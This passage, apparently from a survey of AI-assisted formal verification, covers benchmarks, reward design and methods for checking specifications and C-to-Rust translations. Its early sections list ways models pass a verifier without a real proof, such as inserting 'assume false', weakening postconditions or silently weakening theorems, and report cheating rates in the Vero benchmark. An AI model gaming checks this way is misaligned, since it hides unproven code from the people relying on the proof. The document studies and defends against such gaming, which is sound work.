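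Wesselink and colleagues add more steps for difficult algorithms. The agent first turns a published description into pseudocode and a contract, and a person reviews both. The tools then lock the contract, and the agent tests a Python version on random inputs before starting the proof. A person can still suggest a different approach if the agent gets stuck.

### Passing the verifier without a proof

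A model can satisfy a verifier by changing what it has to prove. The simplest way is to insert `assume false`, which makes every later obligation trivial because anything follows from a contradiction. The table shows how several such tricks could apply to the `Max` program and which rules exclude them.

| Trick | Example | Rule that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder or assumption | `assume false` in Dafny, `sorry` in Lean, `Admitted` in Rocq | Reject these constructs, and any axiom not on an approved list |
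| Weaker postcondition | Replacing both `ensures` lines with `ensures true` | Copy only the model's code and proof into a fresh copy of the task |
| Stronger precondition | Requiring the array to have exactly one element | The same |
| Changed definition | Redefining a condition used in the contract so that it is always true | Lock every definition that the contract depends on |
| Skipped verification | Marking the method so that Dafny does not check it | Reject such markings |
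| Copied specification | Calling a function in the specification that already computes the answer | Make that function "ghost", so that only proofs can use it |
| Different executable code | Telling Lean to run other code than the code in the proof | Screen for the instructions that allow this |

These tricks occur in practice. In *Vero*, a benchmark described below, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that, of the specifications the strongest agent failed to prove, 14% had answers that the harness rejected as cheating. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a first-hand account of using agents with Rocq, warns that models sometimes weaken a theorem without mentioning it. This is a particular risk when an agent can edit whole files, so a person should compare the final theorem with the original.

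A verifier may also accept a program that has nothing substantial to prove. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier system that generates Dafny code and translates it to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for HumanEval problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those, Dafny checked properties such as termination, but not whether the answer was right. The model was following its prompt, whose example had no postcondition either. Anyone who reports a verification rate should therefore also report how many of the programs have a postcondition.

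Some programs meet the contract but ignore other parts of the request. The sorting contract doesn't specify the algorithm, so a model asked for merge sort can submit bubble sort with a valid proof. Checking the proof cannot catch this unless the contract also constrains the algorithm or its speed.

### Training models on verifier feedback

A verifier can replace the tests in reinforcement learning, so that a program that fails on untested inputs earns no reward. As with tests, though, a pass-or-fail reward teaches the model nothing when every attempt fails. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, therefore give partial credit for the obligations that a program satisfies. For each type of obligation c, such as postconditions or array bounds, they compute the share r_c that the verifier does not report as failed, and take a weighted average:

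Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have weight 1 and safety checks such as array bounds have weight 0.5. If a task has two of each and a program fails only one postcondition, the score Ω is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67. The task determines the number of obligations, so a model cannot raise its score by adding trivial invariants.

The full score is

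s = Ω − A − 3P + 2V

A is 1 if the model changed the specification, P is 1 if it used an assumption or another forbidden shortcut in the proof, and V is 1 if the program passes the verifier legitimately. Each is 0 otherwise.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| None | −1.5 |
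| Assumption instead of a proof | −2 or less |

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, on programs from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. They removed the code and proofs and kept the specifications. The share of held-out tasks the model solved rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Training with a reward of 1 for a verified program and 0 for any other raised it to only 71.0%, and training the model to imitate the original solutions lowered it to 53.2%.

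The researchers chose each checkpoint by its score on the held-out tasks, which makes all the trained results look somewhat better than they should. This selection method can hardly explain the gap of more than 20 points between the two rewards, because they chose both checkpoints the same way. Some of the skill also transferred to Verus, which was not used in training. The success rate on HumanEval problems in Verus rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

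The graded reward hardly helped when the model had the code and only needed to restore the missing proof annotations. The model reached 76.7% with the graded reward and 75.2% with the binary one. Partial credit seems to matter most when complete successes are rare at the start.

### The 2025 vericoding benchmark

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues published 12,504 formal specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They took these from existing benchmarks, programming exercises and mathematical library documentation, often using a model to translate between languages. After removing faulty tasks and setting aside a large group of Lean tasks with weak specifications, they tested nine models.

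| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column, but no single model achieved them. Some of the tasks also differed between the three languages. When the researchers inspected a small sample of successful answers, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poorly translated ones. Those proofs were valid, but often for an easier or different problem than the one intended.

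### The same algorithms in three languages

To compare the languages fairly, Zhao and colleagues had experts write matching contracts in all three for 77 textbook algorithms, including balanced trees and maximum flow in a network. They also had a language model judge whether each verified program used the requested algorithm and did not cheat. The first number in each table cell counts all verified programs, and the second counts those that also passed this check.

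| Model | Repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 38 / 33 | 11 / 9 | 18 / 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 43 / 31 | 20 / 19 | 7 / 6 |

Dafny was clearly the easiest language for these models, partly because its integers have no upper limit and it manages memory automatically. In Verus, a program that sums an array also needs a proof that the total fits into a fixed number of bits, and the code has to follow Rust's ownership rules. Verus is also newer, so models have seen less code in it.

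The errors also differed by language. In Dafny, Gemini soon stopped making syntax and type errors and could work on the logic, and its success rate nearly tripled over the repair rounds. In Verus, it kept making these errors to the end. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that do not exist. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics rather than programs, and that five attempts gave them little chance to use the feedback that a person would get after every tactic.

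### A RISC-V interpreter written and verified in 30 minutes

Feedback may matter more than automation in a larger project. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (May 2026) asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 to build an interpreter for RISC-V, a standard set of processor instructions. The agent received English descriptions of 47 instructions and had 30 minutes to write the specifications, code and proofs in Rocq. A separate tool then converted the verified code to C++.

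One of the instructions, JALR, jumps to an address and saves the place to return to. The agent formulated and proved several properties of it:

- The destination register receives the current address plus 4.
- The new address is the sum of a register and an offset, with the last bit set to 0.
- The memory, the other registers and the rest of the machine's state stay the same.

The last property rules out an instruction that gives the right result but also damages unrelated data.

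The agent finished in time without human help. It wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, about half of them specifications and proofs. The Rocq code became 2,848 lines of C++, and another 88 lines of unverified C++ handled input and output. The interpreter passed all 265 tests, and 12 hours of fuzzing with 98.2 million inputs produced no crashes or hangs.

With Dafny instead of Rocq, the same agent did not finish the verification within 30 minutes. It had written 2,070 lines, but the solver kept timing out without showing what was missing, whereas Rocq displayed the remaining goal after each failure. There was only one run in each language, so the comparison does not show that Rocq is generally better for agents. Nobody reviewed the agent's specifications, and a language model wrote the tests, so a misreading of the RISC-V manual could have affected both.

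### Why the 2025 figures are out of date

In the 2025 benchmark, the best single model solved 67% of the tasks derived from DafnyBench. A year later, in Ma and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 97.6% of similar tasks without special training. The two sets of tasks were not identical, and Opus 4.7 could work as an agent for up to 20 turns, while the models in the 2025 benchmark had five attempts. Both the models and the way people use them have improved.

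The easier task of restoring missing proof annotations shows the same trend. The best result on DafnyBench was 68% in 2024 and 89% for a single model in 2025. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.7% with a repair loop. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that this benchmark does not fully test proofs that depend on a larger repository, so high scores do not mean the general problem is solved.

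*Vero*, from August 2026, tests that harder case. Its 43 Lean projects each have several modules, with 2,705 specifications in total. The agent has 90 minutes to write all the code and prove every specification. GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting completed 27 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, and two other configurations completed two each. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, so Lean is no longer the obstacle it was in 2025. Stronger models have since come out and would probably complete more projects.

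Wesselink and colleagues published the most impressive results for individual algorithms in November 2026. They used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 algorithms in Dafny. The work runs to more than 74,000 lines and includes 2,351 lemmas. About half of the algorithms took one calendar day or less, and others took months, including long pauses. One is the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which determines whether a network stays connected after the removal of any two points. Its proof took 14 days and 9,731 lines, and the researchers know of no earlier machine-checked proof of this algorithm. People supervised the work, so it does not show what an agent can do alone.

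Proofs used to take far more work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel completed in 2009, took about 20 person-years. Galois found in 2025 that formalizing a paper with Claude Code was probably slower than doing it by hand, because an expert had to correct the agent's rare but deep misunderstandings. In early 2026, a newer Claude model wrote 7,800 lines of proof about a compiler in roughly 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the compiler's co-developer several months.

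### What remains hard

Large projects are harder than the success rates for single functions suggest, because their proofs depend on one another. In *Vero*, the other runs succeeded 83.9% of the time on specifications that GPT-5.5 had proved without helper lemmas, but 50.6% of the time on those where its proof had needed a chain of four or more. Agents that completed a project had usually built a shared collection of lemmas, while unsuccessful agents tended to work on each specification separately. Agents also have to find the right lemmas, and *SeVerus* (2026) criticizes an earlier benchmark of 849 Verus tasks for providing them in advance.

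The simple reasoning used for `Max` can fail in concurrent programs. If another thread can change the array while the loop is running, it may increase an element the loop has already passed, so that m is no longer the largest. The proof has to cover every order in which the threads' steps can occur. Concurrent separation logic makes this manageable by tracking which thread may use which data, so a proof can deal with one thread at a time. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used this logic with AI agents to verify a small operating system kernel, although their proof does not yet show that every process keeps making progress. *Vero* has no concurrent programs, but a separate benchmark, *VerusWeave* (2026), covers repairing proofs about them.

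Input and output are difficult to verify because the result depends on disks, networks and other programs. A proof can include them only if someone first describes their behavior mathematically. Fang and Xiong avoided this by keeping input and output outside the verified code, which works well if little of the program handles input and output. In a web application that mostly passes data between a browser and a database, this approach would leave much less of the code to verify.

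Floating-point numbers, the usual computer representation of decimals, do not obey all the laws of arithmetic. They include a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as 0/0, and any ordering comparison with NaN is false. If `Max` worked on floating-point numbers and the first element were NaN, no later element would count as larger, and the program would return NaN. The proof above fails at the second obligation because "`a[i]` is not larger than m" no longer implies that `a[i]` is at most m. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can also give a different total.

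Efficient code is often harder to prove correct. In *Vero*, agents sometimes replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. In the five cases that Ye and colleagues found, the agents proved all 250 specifications this way, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. This is reasonable if speed does not matter, but otherwise the task needs a performance test or a specification that limits the number of steps.

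Proofs also need maintenance. A change to one function can invalidate lemmas elsewhere, and a new version of the verifier can make old proofs time out on unchanged code. Most benchmarks test only the first proof of a fixed program. *KVerus* (2026) describes a system for Rust projects that keep changing. The system solved 51.0% of tasks that depended on several files, and the developers of Asterinas, an operating system kernel written in Rust, accepted 1,387 lines of its proofs after review. The project requires human review as well as the verifier's approval, since reviewers also found incorrect specifications and proofs that needed cleaning up.

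## Checking that the formal specification says what was meant

A proof shows that a program meets its contract, but the contract may not match what the user wanted. Software can't confirm that match on its own. It can compare a program with a formula, or one formula with another, but the user's intention exists only as an English request or an idea in their head.

In the earlier request to remove duplicates from `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, one contract could require `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and another `[1, 3, 4]`. Both are consistent, and a correct program exists for each, so logic alone cannot determine which one the user meant. A trusted reference specification has the same problem, because someone has to check the reference. Lahiri calls the distance between informal requirements and precise program behavior the intent gap. Closing it requires evidence from outside the logic, such as a user's answer, a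 known correct output or a recording of a real system's behavior.

### Ways a specification can be wrong

Suppose the author of the sorting contract forgets the permutation clause. Dafny then accepts this program, where `seq<int>` is a list of integers and `|z|` is the length of `z`:

```
method Sort(l: seq<int>) returns (z: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |z| ==> z[i] <= z[j]
{
  z := [];
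}
```

The empty list counts as ordered because it has no two positions to compare. Adding the missing clause, `ensures multiset(z) == multiset(l)`, makes verification fail, because the program gives the wrong result for every non-empty list.

A specification can also be too strong, and either error can occur in the precondition or the postcondition. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates all four cases with a search task. The program receives a sorted list and a number k, and must return the first position of k, counting from zero, or −1 if k does not occur.

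| Error | Faulty condition | Case that exposes it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strong | Each element is larger than the one before | It excludes `[10, 20, 20, 20, 30]`, a valid input | The proof does not cover lists with repeats |
| Precondition too weak | The list can be in any order | It allows `[3, 2, 3]` | A correct search program may fail to verify |
| Postcondition too strong | The result is a position of k | For k = 24, it rejects −1, the right answer | No program can meet it when k is missing |
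| Postcondition too weak | The result is −1 if k is missing, and otherwise any position of k | For k = 20, it accepts position 3, although the first is 1 | A wrong program can verify |

Agarwal and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the other way round from Lahiri. "Too weak" and "too strong" avoid the confusion.

### How a false statement became provable

A translation into logic can also change the problem without warning. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" as an example. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina, a language model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, turned the step into this theorem:

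```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number, so 3^x can only be 1, 3, 9 and so on. The assumption `h`, that 3^x is 5, can therefore never hold. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean can prove the theorem. When the step had the correct value of 45, Kimina made x a real number, so the assumption could hold.

To measure how often this happens, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematical problems and had a language model make a false version of each. Translation systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute the results. If it proved the translation of a false step, the translator had silently corrected the error. All four specialized translators often did this, especially Goedel, which was also the best of them on correct steps. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini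 3.1 Pro did it much less. The specialized models had probably learned to produce provable statements rather than accurate translations.

This test detects only changes that make a true statement false or a false one true. A translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

In *LeanSide* (2026), human experts found the same pattern in students' work. They judged the system's handling unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct proof steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes did not fit, and the repair loop removed it because the Lean statement could not compile otherwise. A loop that repairs a specification until it compiles can hide an error in the user's request in the same way.

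### The audit of the CLEVER benchmark

People also write faulty specifications. CLEVER, published in 2025, contains 161 small programming problems adapted from HumanEval, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. It sets four tasks:

1. Write a formal specification from the English description, without seeing the reference.
2. Prove that this specification is equivalent to the reference.
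3. Write a program that meets the reference.
4. Prove that the program meets it.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three agent systems on these tasks. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open model Kimi K2.5, each with its own agent software. An agent could report that a task was impossible if it gave rigorous arguments, such as a counterexample.

The audit classified 80 of the 161 reference specifications as erroneous. CLEVER's authors reviewed every finding and accepted them all. Claude's runs produced the list of 81 flawed entries, including one with a faulty helper function. Separate runs of GPT-5.4 and Kimi traced the fault to the reference in 77 of the 81.

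In 48 of the 80 reference specifications, the author made a mistake in expressing the idea in Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 problems, was writing "and" instead of "if … then". For example, no program can satisfy "the list is not empty and m is its largest element" when the list is empty, whereas "if the list is not empty, then m is its largest element" allows any m in that case. Other authors overlooked that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. In 21 problems, the author misinterpreted the description.

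Four entries had faults in parts that the agents could not change. Two of these would have required proving an open conjecture. Another 13 entries had a sound reference but also allowed a different, equally valid reading.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved end to end under CLEVER's rules, of 161 entries | 59 | 56 | 35 |
| Program proved against the reference, on 78 sound entries | 89.7% | 92.3% | 67.9% |
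| Valid specification written and program proved against it, on 157 feasible entries | 96.2% | 90.4% | 75.2% |

In the original evaluation, older models solved only 1 of the 161 entries end to end, with different tools and a limit of 10 minutes. Claude's 59 includes results from an extra run in which it could propose several specifications per problem. The last row is less certain than the others because the agents judged whether their own specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's work.

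A successful proof is poor evidence that the specification is right. For 34 of the 81 flawed entries, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty reference. These included 13 of the 17 entries where the error made the reference weaker, and 21 of the other 64.

### Why equivalence to one reference is a poor score

If the reference specification is wrong, an equivalence test against it rejects correct specifications and accepts those that repeat the mistake. Three of the generated specifications passed CLEVER's equivalence test because they repeated the reference's mistake.

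The score is also misleading when the reference is sound. On the 80 entries without a flaw in the reference or its helper functions, Claude's first two runs produced a valid specification for 77 but proved equivalence for only 61, usually because the description had more than one reasonable interpretation. For example, one problem requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but does not make clear whether a single-digit month is acceptable. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out every reasonable interpretation of 105 entries. Only 15 of the 290 resulting specifications matched the reference.

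Two specifications can even pass the test because both are impossible to meet. Let P(f, x) mean that program f meets the generated specification on input x, and let Q(f, x) mean the same for the reference. CLEVER requires a proof of

∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

If no program can meet either of two specifications on every input, then "f meets the first specification if and only if f meets the second" is true for every program f, because both sides are false. The equivalence therefore holds even if the specifications are unrelated. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications at each input separately, or requiring a program that provably meets each one.

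### How often model-written specifications are faithful

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested translation into Lean on 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced Lean code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two judging models accepted the translations of only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judging models, and confirmed errors in 54, or about 24% of the 227 statements. Feedback from Lean increased the number of translations that compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones were not faithful to the original statements.

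Newer models have largely closed this gap. With one attempt per statement, GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and 21% of its own. A later review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 rejected translations. Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers and so partly judged its own work, but Lean proofs also showed that nine pairs of translations with different grades were equivalent.

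Program contracts have to cover more details, such as which inputs are allowed. Agarwal and colleagues gave agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked for contracts in Verus. Contestants can try to break each other's programs with difficult inputs, so the researchers had invalid inputs and wrong outputs to test the contracts with. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a contract that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Writing the program was often easier. Of 187 problems where GPT-5.3-Codex got the contract wrong, it solved 153 when asked for a Python program instead.

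Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, examined 7,081 files that Verus had accepted, each with a program, a model-written contract and a proof. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which are now old. Only 42.3% of the files passed three further checks, which tested whether the contract was non-trivial, handled known examples correctly and was equivalent to a reference contract. This figure is probably too low, because the equivalence proof can fail even when two contracts are equivalent. The examples alone exposed problems in 23.6% of the files. The reference contracts were not fully reliable either. The researchers selected 61 of the 762 for review and judged 36 of those probably defective.

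### When the formal model does not match the code

For a system of many interacting parts, engineers often write a simplified formal model and prove properties of that. The proof then says something about the real system only if the model behaves like the code. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write such models in TLA+, a language that describes a system's possible states and the steps between them. The benchmark provides the source code of 11 real systems and scores each model in four phases:

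1. **Syntax.** Does it parse?
2. **Execution.** Can a model checker, which explores the possible states, run it without errors?
3. **Conformance.** Does it take the same steps as the real system? The benchmark records real runs and cuts them into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. The model passes a step if the action can lead from the first state to the second.
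4. **Invariants.** Does it have the required properties, such as never letting two processes hold the same lock?

*Can LLMs Model Real World Systems in TLA+*, a SIGOPS article by the team behind the benchmark, reports that leading language models scored nearly 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Claude Sonnet's specification of leader election in ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of servers, has two typical errors. In the real code, a server keeps only the latest vote from each of the others. The specification also kept old votes, so it could reach states that the real system never enters. It also ignored messages from a later election round, whereas the real code updates its round number and then processes the message. A proof about this specification would not cover situations that occur in every election.

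Both errors come from following textbook patterns instead of the code. Agents that can explore the repository do better, and the team's own agent, Specula, gets full scores on the current tasks. The conformance test still covers only recorded behavior. In one case, the recordings contained no example of one lock operation, so the test could not check it.

A formal model that doesn't faithfully represent the code can still be useful for finding bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Claude Opus 5.5 translated the code of Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK into Lean and TLA+, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. If the goal is to show that the code itself is correct, they recommend producing the model with a mechanical translator based on the programming language's semantics. An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare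 the results.

### A procedure for checking a specification

The table applies six checks to the sorting contract without its permutation clause.

| Check | Result for this contract |
|---|---|
| Run it on known good and bad outputs | It accepts `[]` as the result of sorting `[3, 1, 2]` |
| Test it with mutant programs | A sorting program still verifies after its last line is changed to return `[]` |
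| Prove that its assumptions can be met | No problem: every list is an allowed input, and an ordered output always exists |
| Compare independently written versions | A prover cannot derive the permutation clause of a second version from this one |
| Ask the user about a disputed input | The user answers that sorting `[3, 1, 2]` should not give `[]` |
| Have a person read it | The reader notices that the postcondition never mentions the input |

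A tool can check a contract against known outputs by compiling it into a function that returns true or false for a given input and output. A condition is too weak if it accepts a bad output or an invalid input, and too strong if it rejects a good output or a valid input. *VERINA* (2025) describes a model-written postcondition for numbers stored with their last digit first. A bad output showed that the postcondition was too weak, because it accepted `[2, 1, 0]`, which has an unnecessary leading zero, as well as `[2, 1]`. In the test by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 57.8%, but would have scored 76.6% without such cases.

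To measure what examples miss, Wang and colleagues took 395 contracts equivalent to their references and made 943 altered versions, each with one deliberate change. The examples detected 81.8% of the changes, but none of the 72 that made a postcondition too strong. All the correct outputs in the examples came from a reference program, and they also met the stricter postconditions. If a task has several right answers, the examples should therefore include some that the reference program would not produce.

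**Mutant programs.** Mutation testing, which makes small changes to a program to check its test suite, can also check a contract. If a changed program gives different results and still verifies, the postcondition may be too weak. Amaral and Mendes (2025), in *MutDafny*, applied 40 kinds of change to 794 real-world Dafny programs. They examined some of the mutants that still verified by hand and found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code. *DafnyCert* (2026) also searches for an input on which the mutant and the original give different outputs, which excludes mutants that behave identically. Someone still has to decide whether the contract is meant to allow both outputs. A mutant's failure to verify doesn't prove that the contract ruled it out, because the change may have broken a loop invariant without violating the contract.

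**Assumptions.** For a precondition P and a postcondition Q, there are two statements to prove:

- ∃x. P(x): at least one input is allowed.
- ∀x. P(x) → ∃z. Q(x, z): every allowed input has an acceptable output.

The first catches impossible assumptions like the one in Kimina's theorem, and the second catches the mistaken "and" in CLEVER. A verified program that always terminates already establishes the second, since its output serves as z. These checks take little effort but find few errors. Wang and colleagues found an impossible precondition or an always-true postcondition in 104 of the 7,081 accepted files.

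One check is to have two people, or two different models, write a contract from the same request without seeing each other's work. A prover then tries to derive each version from the other. This can catch misreadings and logical errors, unless both authors made the same one. In the CLEVER audit, comparing specifications exposed most of the flawed references, while Claude's attempts to prove programs against them exposed only 44 of the 81 flawed entries. A failed derivation may only mean that the prover was too weak, so the next step is to look for an input on which the versions disagree.

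**Questions to the user.** Such an input lets the user settle an ambiguity, like the one about duplicates, without reading any logic. TiCoder, a system from *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), proposes tests and asks the user whether they are right. To find a test that matched the user's intention, it needed an average of 1.7 questions on one set of short programming problems and 1.5 on another. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a later version in which the user can also answer "undefined" for an input that should never occur, which helps correct the precondition. Each answer settles only one case, but it can be added to the known outputs for later versions of the contract.

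The last check is for a person to read the specification, looking for requirements that are missing from every version and every test. *STL* (2023) reports that people have trouble interpreting specifications in temporal logic, which describes events over time, and that specialists overestimate how readable these are. A language model can't replace the human reader. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own contracts that tests had shown to be wrong, it approved 49 of them.

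The reader can go through the original request sentence by sentence and find the clause of the specification that covers each requirement. The reader should also check the types and helper definitions, since an error there can change the meaning of a contract that looks correct. Someone who knows what the program is for should look for requirements missing from the request itself, as in the earlier case of the database that stored nothing.

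## Translating or optimising a program so that it behaves like the original

When a program is translated into another language or made faster, testers can use the original as the oracle for as many tests as they have time to run. The original also meets requirements that nobody wrote down. In the earlier example, the original key-value store kept its users' values, but the written requirements for the faster version did not include this.

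### What the original leaves open

A rewrite should remove some of the original program's bugs. Wallach (2026) gives the example of a C program that copies a password into an eight-byte buffer. A longer input overwrites the variable that records whether the password was correct, so an intruder can get in without knowing the password. Google's Gemini translated the program into Rust without the flaw, but a check that required identical behavior on every input would have rejected this safer version.

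Two programs can also give the same outputs but take different amounts of time. This matters in cryptography, where an attacker may be able to work out a secret key from small differences in running time. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay from the developers of Lean, describes a rewritten library that passes every test but contains a branch that depends on the key, a leak that comparing outputs cannot reveal.

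Other details may not matter, such as the exact sequence of numbers from C's standard random number generator, which the language standard does not specify. The user has to decide which outputs must match before comparing the programs.

### How signed overflow makes "the same behavior" ambiguous

The C standard gives no meaning at all to certain operations, such as writing outside an array or adding two signed integers whose sum does not fit. After such an operation, which the standard calls undefined behavior, a compiled program may do anything. The following function looks as if it always returns 1, meaning true:

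```
int next_is_larger(int x) { return x + 1 > x; }
```

With 32-bit integers, the largest possible x is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it overflows. Several outcomes are then possible:

| Version | Result for x = 2,147,483,647 |
|---|---|
| C, compiled literally | False, because the sum wraps around to −2,147,483,648 |
| C, with an optimizing compiler | True, because the compiler may assume that overflow never happens |
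| Rust, `x + 1 > x`, debug build | The program stops with an error |
| Rust, `x + 1 > x`, default release build | False |
| Rust, the same comparison with 64-bit integers | True |

All five versions agree on the other 4,294,967,295 inputs. On this one, the standard does not fix the original program's result, so it permits any of the Rust versions. A user who has relied on the old program's wraparound may still need a version that wraps around.

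Researchers usually compare a translation with the original C program only on inputs for which the C program's behaviour is well defined. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) accepts an input only if the C program passes tools that detect undefined operations, under two compilers, and gives the same result at three optimisation levels. Unsigned integer overflow is well defined because the C standard requires the value to wrap around, so a Rust translation that stops with an error when an unsigned multiplication overflows is wrong.

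The rule can exclude inputs that matter. In Wallach's program, the correct password has eight characters, and C adds a byte to mark the end of the text. Even the correct password therefore overflows the eight-byte space, so the rule would exclude the only input that is supposed to succeed.

### Three levels of check

Let C(x) be the original's output on input x, R(x) the new program's output, and D(x) the condition that x is an allowed input on which the original is well defined. The goal is

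∀x. D(x) → R(x) = C(x)

One of the translations Hassnain tested shows how the checks differ. The C function computes the nth hexagonal number, n(2n − 1). The Rust version loops over i from 1 to n, adding 2i − 1 each time, which gives n² instead. The two agree for n = 0 and n = 1, but for n = 2 the C function returns 6 and the Rust version returns 4.

| Check | What a pass guarantees | Effect on this translation |
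|---|---|---|
| Differential testing | Equal outputs on the inputs tested | Finds the bug if the inputs include any n from 2 up |
| Bounded equivalence checking | Equal outputs on every input within a limit | Misses the bug if the limit is 1, and finds it if the limit is 2 |
| Proof of equivalence | Equal outputs on every input that satisfies D | Cannot succeed until someone corrects the loop |

**Differential testing** runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the results. If the languages differ, a test harness has to convert values between them, for example through JSON, a common text format. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) generates the inputs by fuzzing and treats the result as only a weak check of equivalence. The comparison should include everything the user cares about, such as return values, exit codes and written files.

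**Bounded equivalence checking** often relies on symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown x rather than a specific value. The tool follows each path through the two programs, expresses each output as a formula in x, and uses a solver to look for an x that satisfies D but gives different outputs. This method can find a single bad value among billions, like the one in the overflow example. Loops can create endless paths, so the tool usually limits the number of repetitions or the size of the input.

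**A proof of equivalence** removes that limit. Suppose someone corrects the Rust loop to add 4i − 3 at each step. The loop invariant is that after i steps the total is i(2i − 1). The next step adds 4(i + 1) − 3, bringing the total to (i + 1)(2(i + 1) − 1), so the invariant still holds. The proof covers n from 0 to 32,768, because the C overflows for larger n. It also shows that the translation needs a precondition, since for n = −1 the C returns 3, whereas the loop never runs and returns 0.

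Translation validation means proving separately that each translation is correct. The alternative is to prove once that the translator is always correct, as CompCert's developers did for much of their C compiler. Nobody knows how to prove this for a language model, so a system that uses one has to check every translation.

### C-to-Rust translation

Much important software is written in C, and memory errors are among its main security problems. *DARPA's Translating All C to Rust* describes TRACTOR, a US defense research agency program that aims to automate translation from C to Rust and produce code as good as a skilled Rust developer would write. The work began in June 2025. Barrett-Wilt (2025) reports in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* that one team from four universities received $5 million for it.

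Older rule-based translators produce Rust that is verbose and still unsafe. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes another TRACTOR project that combines such tools with language models to rewrite the code in small steps, and uses symbolic analysis to validate those steps. Safe Rust also prevents data races between threads, as Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* explains, but the compiler does not check whether the translation gives the same results as the C program.

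Hassnain surveyed 34 translators that use language models. Eleven of them had released both the C and the Rust in a form that others could run, and all eleven had released faulty translations. In total there were 160 distinct defects, 93 of which caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Six of the systems illustrate how much their own checks differed:

| System | Its own check | Translations tested by Hassnain | Defective | Defective but accepted by the system's check |
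|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | Fuzzing and bounded model checking | 305 | 48 | 48 |
| ACTOR | Hidden tests | 149 | 36 | 26 |
| SACTOR | The C project's end-to-end tests | 34 | 5 | 5 |
| C2SaferRust | Existing test scripts | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| AdaTrans | Example tests and fuzzing | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| FLOURINE | Differential fuzzing | 286 | 6 | 0 |

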